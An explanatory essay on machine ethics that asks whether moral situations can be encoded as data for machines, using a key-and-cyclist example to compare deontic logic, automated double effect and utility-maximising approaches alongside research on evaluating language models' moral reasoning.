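# Can machines approximate human moral reasoning by turning situations into data?

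## What would count as a machine reasoning morally as people do?

Machine ethics is the study of how to enable computers, robots and other automated systems to make moral decisions. Some of these systems serve a single field. For example, a program that matches donated kidneys to patients needs rules for allocating kidneys, but it doesn't need rules about broken promises. The larger hope, much older than computers, is for general-purpose moral reasoning, which can handle any kind of situation. A machine with that ability would take any case a person gave it and return a verdict, a final judgement such as "permissible" or "wrong".

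A machine works only on data, so a person or another machine must first turn the situation into data. This requires a formalism, which is a fixed notation with rules, such as a logic or a utility function (a formula that gives each outcome a number for how good it is). An encoding is the description of a particular situation in a formalism, or the act of producing that description.

### From situation to verdict

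In an everyday example, the key-and-cyclist case, a woman has promised to deliver a key to a friend by six o'clock. On the way she meets an injured cyclist. It is raining, the bicycle is green, and another passer-by has already called an ambulance. Should she stop or go on to deliver the key?

Most people could answer in a few seconds, but doing so takes several steps. The woman perceives a shape on the road and a wheel still turning. She describes this to herself as a person who is hurt, rather than someone resting. She picks out the morally relevant features, which are the facts that count for or against an action. These include the promise, the injury and the ambulance call, but not the colour of the bicycle. The rain might be relevant, since a hurt person lying in the wet gets cold. Then she weighs the features against one another and reaches a conclusion.

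Researchers who test machines divide moral reasoning into similar steps, though they tend to start later in the sequence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) lists four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, converting those facts into moral considerations, weighing considerations that conflict, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) includes the ability to notice that information is missing. For example, the woman might want to know how badly the cyclist is hurt, or whether her friend is locked out in the rain.

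A formalism performs the last steps of this sequence, weighing and concluding, provided that someone has supplied the priorities or the numbers. A logic derives a conclusion from premises and priorities, and a utility function uses numbers to rank the possible acts. Perceiving and describing the situation must happen first. Picking out the relevant features usually happens beforehand too, because whoever writes down the promise and leaves out the green paint has already decided what counts. Even the plain English version above reflects some of this selection, since "promised" and "injured" are not neutral words.

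Most tests of current systems also leave out the early steps. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical abilities of large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer requests. Almost all the papers used cases in which the relevant features already stood out. They found only one that gave a model a raw stream of information and left it to find the moral details, an ability they call moral sensitivity.

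### A short history of the ambition

In the late seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a universal notation, with a symbol for every basic concept and rules for calculating with the symbols. He thought people could then settle moral disagreements by calculation, but he never completed the notation.

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) proposed a more definite calculation, based on pleasures and pains. For each person an act affects, the person judging it considers how intense each pleasure or pain is, how long it will last, how certain it is, how soon it will come, and whether it will lead to more of the same or to its opposite, then adds up the two sides. Bentham thought of this as a standard to keep in view and did not expect anybody to do the full calculation before every moral judgement. The book does not explain how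 to measure intensity.

John Rawls instead started from the judgements that competent people make when they are calm, informed and have nothing to gain, in his 1951 paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics". He then sought principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same judgements, case by case. The procedure still needed a person to recognise which principle a case fell under. Rawls later developed the idea into reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements to each other until they cohere.

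The phrase "machine ethics" dates from a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop, but the field took shape only after 2000. Its researchers could draw on three families of moral theory. Under consequentialism, an action is right if it brings about the most well-being, or the best outcome on some other measure. Under deontology, it is right if it complies with the moral rules or duties that apply to it. Under virtue ethics, it is right if it shows good character, such as courage or kindness.

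In 2005, Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach divided approaches to building moral machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, a scheme that is still used. In a top-down system, programmers translate a theory or a set of guidelines that people already accept into code, which can lose or distort its meaning. A bottom-up system learns from cases that people have labelled with the right answers, but it can pick up the wrong rule from them and apply it to new cases. Hybrid systems combine the two approaches.

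In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) aim to express theories of ethics as algorithms that turn a specific input into a precise output, such as a moral judgement. Their model is David Marr's work on vision, which treated seeing as a computation and helped both psychologists and engineers. Their method is a computational version of reflective equilibrium. In kidney exchange, for example, maximising the number of transplants is a natural first principle, but several allocations may reach the same maximum, so the algorithm needs a way to choose among them. Suppose the designers give priority to patients in better general health. If tests then show that this puts poorer patients at a disadvantage, because they tend to have more illnesses at once, the designers revise the principle and test again.

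*Limitations of Computational Morality*, an article on whether AI could improve people morally, calls this programme misguided because it lacks a clear grasp of ethics in practice and of what reflective equilibrium requires. The objection seems stronger against the general ambition than against the kidney case, where everyone knows in advance what there is to allocate and who the candidates are. Researchers are still pursuing the programme. A project description from the John Templeton Foundation sets out a plan to describe people's moral reasoning as "algorithmic moral grammars", which researchers could then use to compare and steer language models.

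### How general were the machines that people designed?

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) give the best count of what the field had produced before capable language models arrived, in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. They found 49 papers describing 48 machines. Some of these machines were not working programs, because the count also included specifications that were detailed enough.

Almost three in four of the proposals were general, in that their designers did not tie them to a field such as medicine or warfare. Leaving out a domain takes no work, so this is weak evidence of progress towards general-purpose moral reasoning. More than half of the papers reported either no evaluation or an informal one, such as a few worked examples. Only 27 per cent of the machines processed their input automatically, and for the rest a person had to prepare the case by hand. A machine may accept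 any situation once somebody has encoded it, but still perform only the last two steps from situation to verdict.

About 36 per cent of the machines took input in logical notation, 30 per cent in natural or structured language, 21 per cent as numbers and 34 per cent as real or simulated sensor data, with some overlap. Logical reasoning was the most common technique, and only about a tenth of the papers relied on learning alone. Deontology and consequentialism were the most common theories. Two papers followed particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general principles, and none followed virtue ethics by itself. Rules are easier to program than character, but some later work has turned to virtue ethics. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), for example, proposes a framework based on it.

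Tolmeijer and colleagues favoured building machines for particular fields, where experts can at least agree on typical tasks and good answers. For machine ethics as a whole, they found no benchmarks and no consensus on what the correct output would be. Language models have since removed the need for hand-built encoding, because they accept a case in ordinary prose. There is still no settled view of what a correct output is, and that depends on what one wants the machine to approximate.

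### Three meanings of "approximate"

In the simplest sense, a machine approximates human moral reasoning if it gives the same verdicts as people. This is the easiest thing to measure, and researchers often do. Of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, all but one scored models on their verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Fewer than half asked the model to justify its verdicts.

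The moral Turing test, which Allen and two colleagues proposed in 2000, compares whole conversations rather than only verdicts. A machine passes if people cannot tell its moral talk from a person's. One recent version, *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to standard dilemmas from 30 people and two old language models of the GPT-3.5 family. Each answer was a yes or no with a written justification, and 153 new participants guessed whether it came from a person or an AI. Because such a test measures resemblance, a machine compared with people who reason badly passes by reasoning badly in the same way, and one that reasoned much better than they did might fail because participants could tell it apart.

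"Approximate" can also mean reasoning as well as people do. A machine can meet this standard while disagreeing with most people, as long as it identifies the considerations that matter and handles them sensibly. But somebody has to say what counts as good moral reasoning. Researchers often ask philosophers to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an analysis, and the evaluation can be no better than the rubric.

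The most demanding meaning concerns the basis for a machine's answers. In a 2026 proposal in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Joshua May, a co-author, explains in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger of confusing the two, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

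*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge. The usual worry about human speakers was that their performance falls short of their competence, as when a tired person garbles a sentence. With language models, the worry is that the sentences may be better than the competence behind them. The paper also mentions a stronger sense of moral competence that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and denies that current models have it. An experiment has some hope of testing only the weaker sense, which is the ability to reach acceptable verdicts by recognising and weighing the relevant considerations.

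Such an experiment changes one fact at a time. In May's examples, deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong, but much less so when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The key-and-cyclist case can be varied in the same way. Making the bicycle red should not change the verdict, but removing the passer-by who called the ambulance should make the case for stopping much stronger. A machine whose verdict changes when the bicycle is red is not responding to moral considerations, even if its original answer read well. Passing many such trials is evidence of competence but not proof, since the machine may have met similar pairs in training.

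### The value problem and the norm problem

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give part of this a more exact form. They distinguish two tasks that researchers often run together. In the value problem, the machine receives a moral question *q* and has to predict

P(*j* | *q*, π),

the probability of each judgement *j* that a population π would produce when faced with *q*. In the norm problem, the machine receives *q* and a moral theory *T*. It has to produce a judgement *j* and a justification *r* for it. The justification must start from what *T* lays down and from the morally relevant features of *q*, and it must reach *j* by valid steps.

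Suppose 80 per cent of a town would say the woman should stop for the cyclist and 20 per cent would say she should keep her promise. A machine that returns 0.8 and 0.2 has solved the value problem for that question and that town, but it may have taken the numbers from an old opinion poll. It need not represent a promise in any way, and it has not provided an *r*.

Suppose another machine has a theory with a single principle: keep every promise that it is possible to keep. The woman made a promise and can still be there by six, so it follows that she should walk on. The derivation is valid, so the machine has solved the norm problem for this theory, but four-fifths of the town think its answer is wrong. Success at either task therefore doesn't guarantee success at the other.

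Kierans and colleagues criticize researchers for regularly using tests of values as if they were tests of norms. Their main example is Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about, with headings such as care, fairness and loyalty. A model that scores high on care treats harm as important. So would a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, and a follower of Kant, who refuses to use a person merely as a means whatever the total. These two can reach opposite verdicts on the same case, and the care score does not distinguish between them.

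The value problem makes the first meaning of "approximate" precise. It requires the machine to match how people's answers split, as well as the majority's answer. The norm problem covers only part of what people mean by reasoning well. It tests a derivation against whatever theory the tester supplies, and even a foolish theory has valid derivations. Someone who judges wisely without using a theory would fail the test. A valid *r* also doesn't establish competence, because a system might reach its verdict in some other way and compose the derivation afterwards.

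The definition also assumes that "the morally relevant features of *q*" are already available. Kierans and colleagues call this the feature problem, and report that the field has no general method for finding these features in a new situation. In the earlier *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, Haas calls the wider difficulty the "translation problem", which is how to turn what we know about human norms and values into a form that an artificial system can use. She thinks it is more tractable than most people have assumed, and her answer relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. In her example, a simulated agent moves around a simple grid and learns to trade off profit against fair dealing.

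Her optimism depends partly on the claim that the human mind is evaluative by nature. *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a seminar she gave, makes the conclusion conditional on empirical support for that claim. The grid is also limited, because the agent learns how much profit to give up for fairness only after the designer has decided that profit and fairness are the two things at stake. The woman with the key has to work out for herself what is at stake on the road to her friend's house.

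## Can a moral situation be described in logic?

A logic is a notation for statements, with rules for deriving new statements from old ones. If the starting statements are true and every step follows the rules, the conclusion is also true, and anyone who doubts it can check the steps. This makes logic attractive for a machine whose verdicts must be justified. Ordinary logic describes what is the case, but describing a moral situation also requires a way to express what ought to happen and track what changes.

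### Predicates, duties and time

The basic unit is the predicate, which gives a thing a property or relates it to other things. Injured(cyclist) means the cyclist is hurt, and Promised(woman, friend) means the woman has made her friend a promise. The symbols ¬, ∧ and → stand for "not", "and" and "if … then".

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, uses an operator O, so that O(*p*) means "it ought to be that *p*". The same operator can define an act as forbidden if it ought not to happen, O(¬*p*), and as permitted if it is not forbidden, ¬O(¬*p*). The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published the first plausible system in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes the many ways in which obligation behaves like necessity. The major difference is that whatever is necessary is true, while what ought to happen often does not happen.

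Standard deontic logic, the best-known system, has three principles:

- Logical truths ought to be the case.
- If O(*p* → *q*) and O(*p*), then O(*q*).
- If O(*p*), then not O(¬*p*). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

We can imagine a set of ideal worlds in which everyone does everything they ought to do. O(*p*) is true if *p* is true in all of them.

The event calculus deals with time. It separates events, which happen at a moment, from states, such as being injured, which last. The line happens(*e*, *t*) means that event *e* happens at time *t*, and initiates(*e*, *s*) means that *e* starts the state *s*. Under a general rule, a state that has started continues until some event ends it, so nobody has to write down that the cyclist is still hurt a minute after the fall. Programs that use the calculus usually also assume that unrecorded events did not happen.

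### The key and the cyclist, line by line

Suppose that the woman reaches the cyclist at time 4, and that stopping would make her miss six o'clock. One encoding of the facts is:

1. happens(promise, 1)
2. initiates(promise, promised)
3. happens(fall, 2)
4. initiates(fall, injured)
5. happens(ambulance-call, 3)
6. initiates(ambulance-call, help-coming)
7. ¬(deliver ∧ stop)

The last line means that she cannot both deliver the key on time and stop. From the others, the event calculus derives that at time 4 the promise still stands, the cyclist is still injured and help is coming. The encoding now needs some duties, and the obvious ones are:

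8. holds(promised, *t*) → O(deliver)
9. holds(injured, *t*) → O(stop)

These two rules produce O(deliver) and O(stop). But in any world where she stops, she does not deliver the key, so O(stop) leads to O(¬deliver). Delivering the key is now both obligatory and forbidden, which standard deontic logic rules out. This is worse than a tie between two duties, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that she ought to steal the bicycle.

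Logicians have built systems that contain such conflicts without collapsing. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) applies one family of them to moral dilemmas, so that both duties can stand and nothing absurd follows. That is a fair description of how a person in a dilemma feels, but it does not tell the woman which way to walk. For a verdict, somebody has to decide when one duty gives way to the other. The encoder might rewrite the rules like this:

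8. holds(promised, *t*) ∧ ¬(holds(injured, *t*) ∧ ¬holds(help-coming, *t*)) → O(deliver)
9. holds(injured, *t*) ∧ ¬holds(help-coming, *t*) → O(stop)

Help is coming, so she has a duty to deliver but no duty to stop. She can't do both, so the verdict is that she should go on and that stopping would be wrong.

So far, the program responds correctly to changes in the situation. If the encoder deletes the ambulance call from line 5, the program finds no record of any help and reverses its verdict to say that she ought to stop. The colour of the bicycle cannot affect the result, because no line mentions it.

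The first verdict is harsher than most people's. Many would say that she *may* go on because somebody has called an ambulance, but few would call it wrong to wait with a hurt stranger in the rain. To allow both choices, the encoder would have to change the rules again. Whoever added the exception for the ambulance also already thought that the ambulance mattered. Default logics let an encoder state rules and exceptions separately, which is tidier, but someone must still supply the exceptions.

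### What if she doesn't bring the key?

When people fail to do what they ought to do, further duties arise, such as apologising or limiting the damage. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. In 1963, Roderick Chisholm used an example about a man who ought to help his neighbours to show that such obligations cause problems for deontic logic.

The woman with the key can take his place. Suppose the ambulance has collected the cyclist and nothing now excuses her, but she goes home anyway. Let *k* mean that she brings the key, and *c* that she tells her friend she is coming. Four statements seem true:

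1. She ought to bring the key: O(*k*).
2. It ought to be that, if she brings it, she says she is coming: O(*k* → *c*).
3. If she does not bring it, she ought not to say she is coming: ¬*k* → O(¬*c*).
4. She does not bring it: ¬*k*.

This list is reasonable, since the friend should not stand in the rain waiting for a key that will never arrive. But the first two statements yield O(*c*), so she ought to say she is coming. The last two yield O(¬*c*), so she ought not to say it, and standard deontic logic does not allow both obligations.

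Rewriting statement 2 in the same form as statement 3 removes the contradiction, but the new version adds nothing to statement 4. The "ought" in statement 2 covers the whole "if … then", while in statement 3 it covers only the second half, so statement 2 would become *k* → O(*c*). In classical logic, an "if … then" statement with a false first half is automatically true. Statement 4 says that she does not bring the key, so the new version follows from it, but so does "if she brings the key, she ought to burn down the house".

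Writing statement 3 as O(¬*k* → ¬*c*) fails in a similar way. The formula already follows from statement 1, because she brings the key in every ideal world and the condition ¬*k* is never met there. O(*c*) still follows from the first two statements, so she would be obliged to promise to come even as she walks home. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) uses Chisholm's puzzle as a student exercise and describes the same choice between inconsistency and redundancy.

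The trouble is that the ideal worlds contain no broken promises, so they cannot show what to do after breaking one. They also contain no accidents that somebody should have prevented, which produces another well-known oddity. If the woman ought to help an injured cyclist, then every ideal world contains an injured cyclist for her to help, so there ought to be an injured cyclist.

The commonest repair is to make obligation conditional. In a dyadic deontic logic, O(*q* | *p*) means that *q* ought to be the case given *p*. One version, by Lennart Åqvist, ranks possible worlds from better to worse, and O(*q* | *p*) is true if *q* holds in the best of the worlds where *p* does. In the woman's case the ranking could run as follows:

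- best: she brings the key and says she is coming;
- next: she brings it and says nothing;
- worse: she neither brings it nor says she will;
- worst: she says she is coming and stays away.

In the best world overall, she brings the key. In the best world where she brings it, she says so, and in the best world where she doesn't, she keeps quiet. All the duties are now true together, and none follows from the others.

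A machine that has to act still faces a difficulty. From O(¬*c* | ¬*k*) and the fact ¬*k*, it seems sensible to conclude O(¬*c*), that she ought to keep quiet. From O(*k*) and O(*c* | *k*), it also seems sensible to conclude O(*c*). Together these steps bring the contradiction back, so a logic has to restrict at least one of them. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists this distinction among the many repairs of the past 50 years. Its own solution treats norms as constraints that other norms can override. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) derives some duties only where they are consistent with the facts.

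Another group of repairs puts times on the obligations. The woman ought to bring the key while there is still time, and after that she ought not to say she is coming. This works if she sends her message after she has failed to bring the key. But a friend wants to know in advance, so she may have to decide what to say at half past five, when she could still go but knows she won't.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a logic specifically for contrary-to-duty cases and published versions of it in 1997 and 2002, but it too has needed revision. The bibliography of *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) lists a 2017 article on a conflict between some of the logic's own conditions and a 2022 revision by Carmo and Jones. These difficulties don't make the problem insoluble, but anyone who wants to encode morality in logic has to choose among many logics, and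 the choice affects which duties follow.

### Three systems and the people who wrote their encodings

The doctrine of double effect is a traditional principle about acts that do both good and harm. It permits such an act if the agent does not intend the harm, does not use it as a means to the good, and does much more good than harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned this into conditions that a program can check. Their logic combines the event calculus with a conditional O and with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends. An act passes if

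- no norm forbids it;
- the net value of its effects is above a threshold, γ;
- the agent intends some good effect and no bad one;
- no bad effect is a means to a good one.

They describe a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but leave it out of the formal version because it requires reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

The program also tests whether a harm is a means to a good effect or only a side effect. It removes every axiom that mentions anything involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it doesn't, the harm was a means. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill people on the track. In one version, an agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one man. The others still survive if the axioms that mention him are removed, so his death is a side effect. In the other version,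 the agent pushes the man in front of the trolley to stop it. Without the axioms that mention him, nothing stops the trolley, so the harm to him is a means of saving the others.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the axioms by hand, 39 for the switch and 38 for the push. They gave each death a value of −1, set γ at 0.5 and included the obligation to save the people on the track, from which the program derived the agent's intentions. Each simulation took about a second. The program accepted the switch and rejected the push, as the doctrine requires, and the two cases differed only in the test for means. Both were among the 19 dilemmas that Marc Hauser and colleagues had given to human participants. The test shows that the formalization works on cases its designers chose and encoded, but not how the program would do on a case that somebody else wrote.

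The means test is also cruder than the idea behind it. The man's body stops the trolley, and would do so even if he survived. The program removes the whole man, so it can't distinguish using him from using his death. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and mention cases where the harm and the result involve the same objects.

In the key-and-cyclist case, stopping harms the friend by making them wait. The wait is not a means of helping the cyclist, because the cyclist still gets help when the friend is removed from the axioms. Whether the doctrine permits stopping then depends on the numbers assigned to the friend getting wet and the cyclist being comforted, and on whether another norm forbids stopping. The earlier encoding did forbid it, so stopping would fail the first condition. The doctrine can be applied only after someone has settled these numbers and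 norms.

To check whether a system complies with the doctrine, a program also needs access to the system's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine, even though their acts are identical. A later paper, *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019), reports that researchers have used the same logic to model weakness of will and virtue ethics, and that the logic needs new methods of automated proof.

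A different design leaves part of the work to observation. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, start from an action plan, which consists of an act and the agent's reasons for it. They write this as C(*a*) ⇒ₐ A(*a*): agent *a* takes the reasons C to justify the act A. One of their principles, based on Kant, is that people should act only on reasons that everyone could act on at once. Applied to a plan, it generates a test proposition:

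◇ₐ P( ∀*x* ( C(*x*) ⇒ₓ A(*x*) ) ∧ C(*a*) ∧ A(*a*) )

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". The whole formula means that *a* can rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while *a*'s own reasons still held and *a* still acted on them. If the formula is false, the plan is unethical.

In their example, someone steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and he could no longer get away with it, so the test proposition is false. Researchers could look for evidence of this by asking shop owners how they would respond. The machine takes its principle from ethics and uses observation only to judge whether the proposition is true, so it does not infer what people ought to do from what they happen to do.

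Whether a plan passes depends largely on how the encoder states the reasons. Suppose the woman's plan is to break a promise whenever she would rather do something else. If everybody did that, nobody would rely on promises, so the plan fails. Now suppose her plan is to break a promise when she meets an injured person. People already expect that exception, so promises could easily survive it, and the plan passes. Both plans may describe the woman kneeling by the bicycle. Kim and colleagues require the most general reasons that the agent actually takes to justify the act. This helps, but a machine would still have to find out what those reasons are.

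Kim and colleagues add a test based on total well-being and another based on respect for other people's plans. The second test can be too lenient. For example, when a driver brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian with another car close behind, the braking passes because it is *possible* that the car behind will not crash, "even if this is improbable". Under that wording, small and large risks count the same. They wrote all the encodings for their own examples, and they borrowed the notation of logic without defining a full deductive system. They did not build a program or run any tests.

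Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO focuses less on reaching verdicts. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes it as a program that takes an engineering-ethics problem and identifies relevant principles from a professional code for engineers. It reasons by comparing cases, as lawyers often do. A related program by McLaren, Truth-Teller, compares two situations and lists reasons for and against telling the truth in each.

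Before SIROCCO can process a case, someone has to write it in the program's transcription language, which uses a fixed vocabulary to set out who did what, and in what order. The program then suggests principles and earlier cases that might help, and leaves the judgement to the user. A test of such a program can measure only whether it finds the principles and cases that experts would cite. Engineers have a written code and an archive of decided cases to search, but no such archive exists for cases about keys, promises and strangers in the road.

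### Do people encode situations too?

In all these systems a person encodes the situation for the machine. The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks that people go through a similar stage themselves, without noticing, when they make moral judgements. *Universal moral grammar* (2007) compares moral judgement to language. Speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rule, which Noam Chomsky explained by an unconscious grammar. Mikhail proposes that people also have an unconscious moral grammar, much of it innate.

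On Mikhail's account, a person who hears a story first converts it into a structured description. The mind puts the events in order, works out what caused what, marks the good and bad effects, and separates what the agent intended from the side effects before applying any rules. Trolley cases need two rules, both familiar to lawyers. One is a ban on intentional battery, meaning harmful contact without consent, and the other is the principle of double effect. The listener can infer battery, means and side effects even if the story doesn't mention them.

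Only about 10 to 15 per cent of people find it acceptable to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley and save five others, according to *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers*, while many more accept flipping a switch that diverts the trolley from five people to one. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* also found this gap. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so people must be responding to something in the structure of the act.

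The gap alone does not show which feature matters. Pushing involves physical contact and pulling a switch does not, so a rule against contact would predict much the same answers, as *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* points out. Hauser's other dilemmas were meant to separate this explanation from double effect, but one of them is hard to reconcile with double effect. In that dilemma, the agent switches the trolley onto a loop that leads back to the main track, and the trolley would kill the people there if it did not hit a man on the loop first. Hitting the man is a means of saving the others, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that people tend to accept the switch. They mention a looser principle, the doctrine of triple effect, which allows harm as a means provided the agent doesn't intend it.

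The main rival explanation, from the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues, is that moral intuitions come from at least two processes, an emotional response inherited from our primate ancestors and a general ability to reason. In their account, pushing a man triggers the emotional response and pulling a switch mostly doesn't, so no legal description of the act is needed to explain the intuitions. The cross-cultural study offers some evidence against a simple form of this view. The study's prediction was that worse consequences would arouse more emotion and so lead people to reject more sacrifices, but the severity of the harm made no difference.

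*Can We Understand Moral Thinking?* (2018) makes the broader criticism that, although people do distinguish acts from omissions and care about intentions, these patterns may be products of the underlying mechanism rather than a description of it. A rule can predict what people say even if they don't follow it. Mikhail himself claims only that the evidence gives "at least modest support" to an innate moral faculty. Trolley stories are also very short and contain little except the acts that matter, so they reveal less about how a person would identify the same structure on a busy road.

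If Mikhail is right, a program that converts stories into acts, causes and intentions would copy a real step in human moral reasoning. If Greene is right, it might still reach the same verdicts as people, but by a different process.

### What a proof is worth

Whichever view is correct, a derivation has advantages over a bare verdict. A person who dislikes the answer can trace it to a particular line, such as the exception for the ambulance, and dispute that line. Anyone can then work out the effects of changing it. A program can also check the rules for contradictions before a machine acts on them. Chisholm's four statements look harmless in English, and the difficulty became clear only in a formal system. This matters outside philosophy too, since *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* notes that the contrary-to-duty pattern occurs in the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection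 law.

A proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose a program must decide whether someone should break a promise in order to help a cyclist with a grazed knee. If the person encoding the situation describes the cyclist as "injured", the program will validly derive a duty to stop. Someone else might write "shaken", and the program would derive the opposite just as validly. To represent the difference, somebody would have to add degrees of injury, and then decide which degree outweighs a promise.

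The designers must also define the vocabulary before they see the case. Suppose the friend is diabetic and the key opens the house where she keeps her insulin. A person who learns this sees at once that the promise has become urgent. The encoding has no predicate for insulin and no rule that connects keys to medicine, so the program would give the same verdict as before. Its designers could add both, but the next case may need other additions. Language models can now translate a story into logical statements, which saves people the labour, but the model then determines which predicates are used.

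## Can every moral view be written as a quantity to maximise?

Numbers can express degrees of injury without any new vocabulary. A utility function might give a grazed knee −1 and a broken leg −50, and every later step then takes account of the difference. Since people rarely know exactly what an act will lead to, the usual way to score an act is by its expected utility. This multiplies the utility *u* of each possible outcome *o* by the probability that the act *a* leads to it, and adds the results:

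EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

On this approach, the right act is the one with the highest total.

### The key and the cyclist in numbers

Suppose nobody else has stopped or called for help. The woman thinks that stopping has a 0.3 chance of preventing a harm of 10, and that being late is a harm of 2. Stopping is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 2, so she should stop. If help is already there, the chance that her stopping prevents the harm drops to 0.1. Stopping is then worth only 1, so she should go on. The two options are equal when the chance is 0.2.

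Some changes to the case are easier to represent in this encoding than in logic. If help arrives, a probability falls, so nobody has to write an exception into a rule. If the friend needs the key to reach her insulin, the penalty for lateness can rise from 2 to 40, though someone has to choose that number.

The 0.3 is a claim about the world. A researcher could in principle check it against accident records, after deciding which accidents resemble this one, but no record contains the 10 or the 2.

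The standard justification for such numbers is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list its four conditions on a person's preferences between prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
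- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third prospect, at the same odds, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is some utility function whose expected value ranks prospects exactly as the person does. The theorem doesn't fix the function's zero point or unit, so the woman could replace 10 and 2 with 50 and 10 and nothing would change, because only the ratio matters here.

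Continuity suggests a way to measure that ratio. We can ask the woman for the smallest chance of averting the harm that would make it worth being late. If she answers "one in five", the harm counts five times as much as the lateness. But anyone who would stop for a one-in-five chance would also stop for a chance of 0.3, so the calculation only repeats a judgement she has already made. It is more useful for applying her judgement consistently when the probabilities, or what she would have to give up, are different.

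The weights can also come from other people's preferences, as Awad and colleagues suggest for breaking ties in the kidney case. Learning weights from people's choices has its own problems.

### Making the broken promise part of the outcome

The calculation includes a penalty for lateness but none for breaking a promise. If the friend is asleep until seven, lateness carries no penalty, so the promise has no effect on the result. Many people would say the promise still matters.

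The philosopher James Dreier describes a general remedy, which is to build whatever features count as relevant under a theory into the consequences. Here, the broken promise itself becomes a bad consequence. If it adds 1.5 points against stopping, the total against is 3.5 and the total in favour is still only 3, so the woman should leave the cyclist even if nobody else is there. Philosophers call this strategy consequentialising, and some think it works for every moral theory.

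Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that it does not, even on a definition meant to make it as easy as possible. He sets probabilities aside and treats each act as leading to one complete possible world. A theory is consequentialist, on his definition, if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the right options in every choice are the top-ranked ones. Brown proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

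- Agent neutrality: which outcomes are right to choose does not depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: in every choice, at least one option is right.
- Dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, then *y* is wrong in every choice that includes *x*.

Many ordinary moral views violate agent neutrality. Suppose people ought to keep their own promises, even if this leads others to break theirs. In one possible world, a woman keeps her promise and a stranger breaks his. In another, she breaks hers and he keeps his. If the choice were hers, she ought to bring about the first world, but if it were his, he ought to bring about the second. No single ranking can put each of these worlds above the other.

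The obvious repair is to give each person a separate ranking. Brown objects that his definition requires exactly one ranking, but many would fit the theory equally well, because comparisons between one person's position and another's would never affect anybody's choice. This is a good objection to the claim that there is a single good that everyone ought to maximise, but it matters much less to a programmer, who can store one function for each agent. Philosophers also dispute the limit itself. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, defends a consequentialism that uses agent-neutral value but is consistent with such constraints. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that some versions of deontology are agent-neutral.

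Dilemmas are a harder problem. If a theory absolutely forbids both breaking a promise and leaving an injured person, whatever the woman does is wrong. But a complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, so a maximising machine would label the less bad option right. Brown thinks allowing gaps in the ranking does not help, because an option that nothing beats is still one of the best, and a consequentialist has to permit it. He finds moral dilemmas implausible, so he counts this result in consequentialism's favour, but anyone who believes in dilemmas will see it as a distortion.

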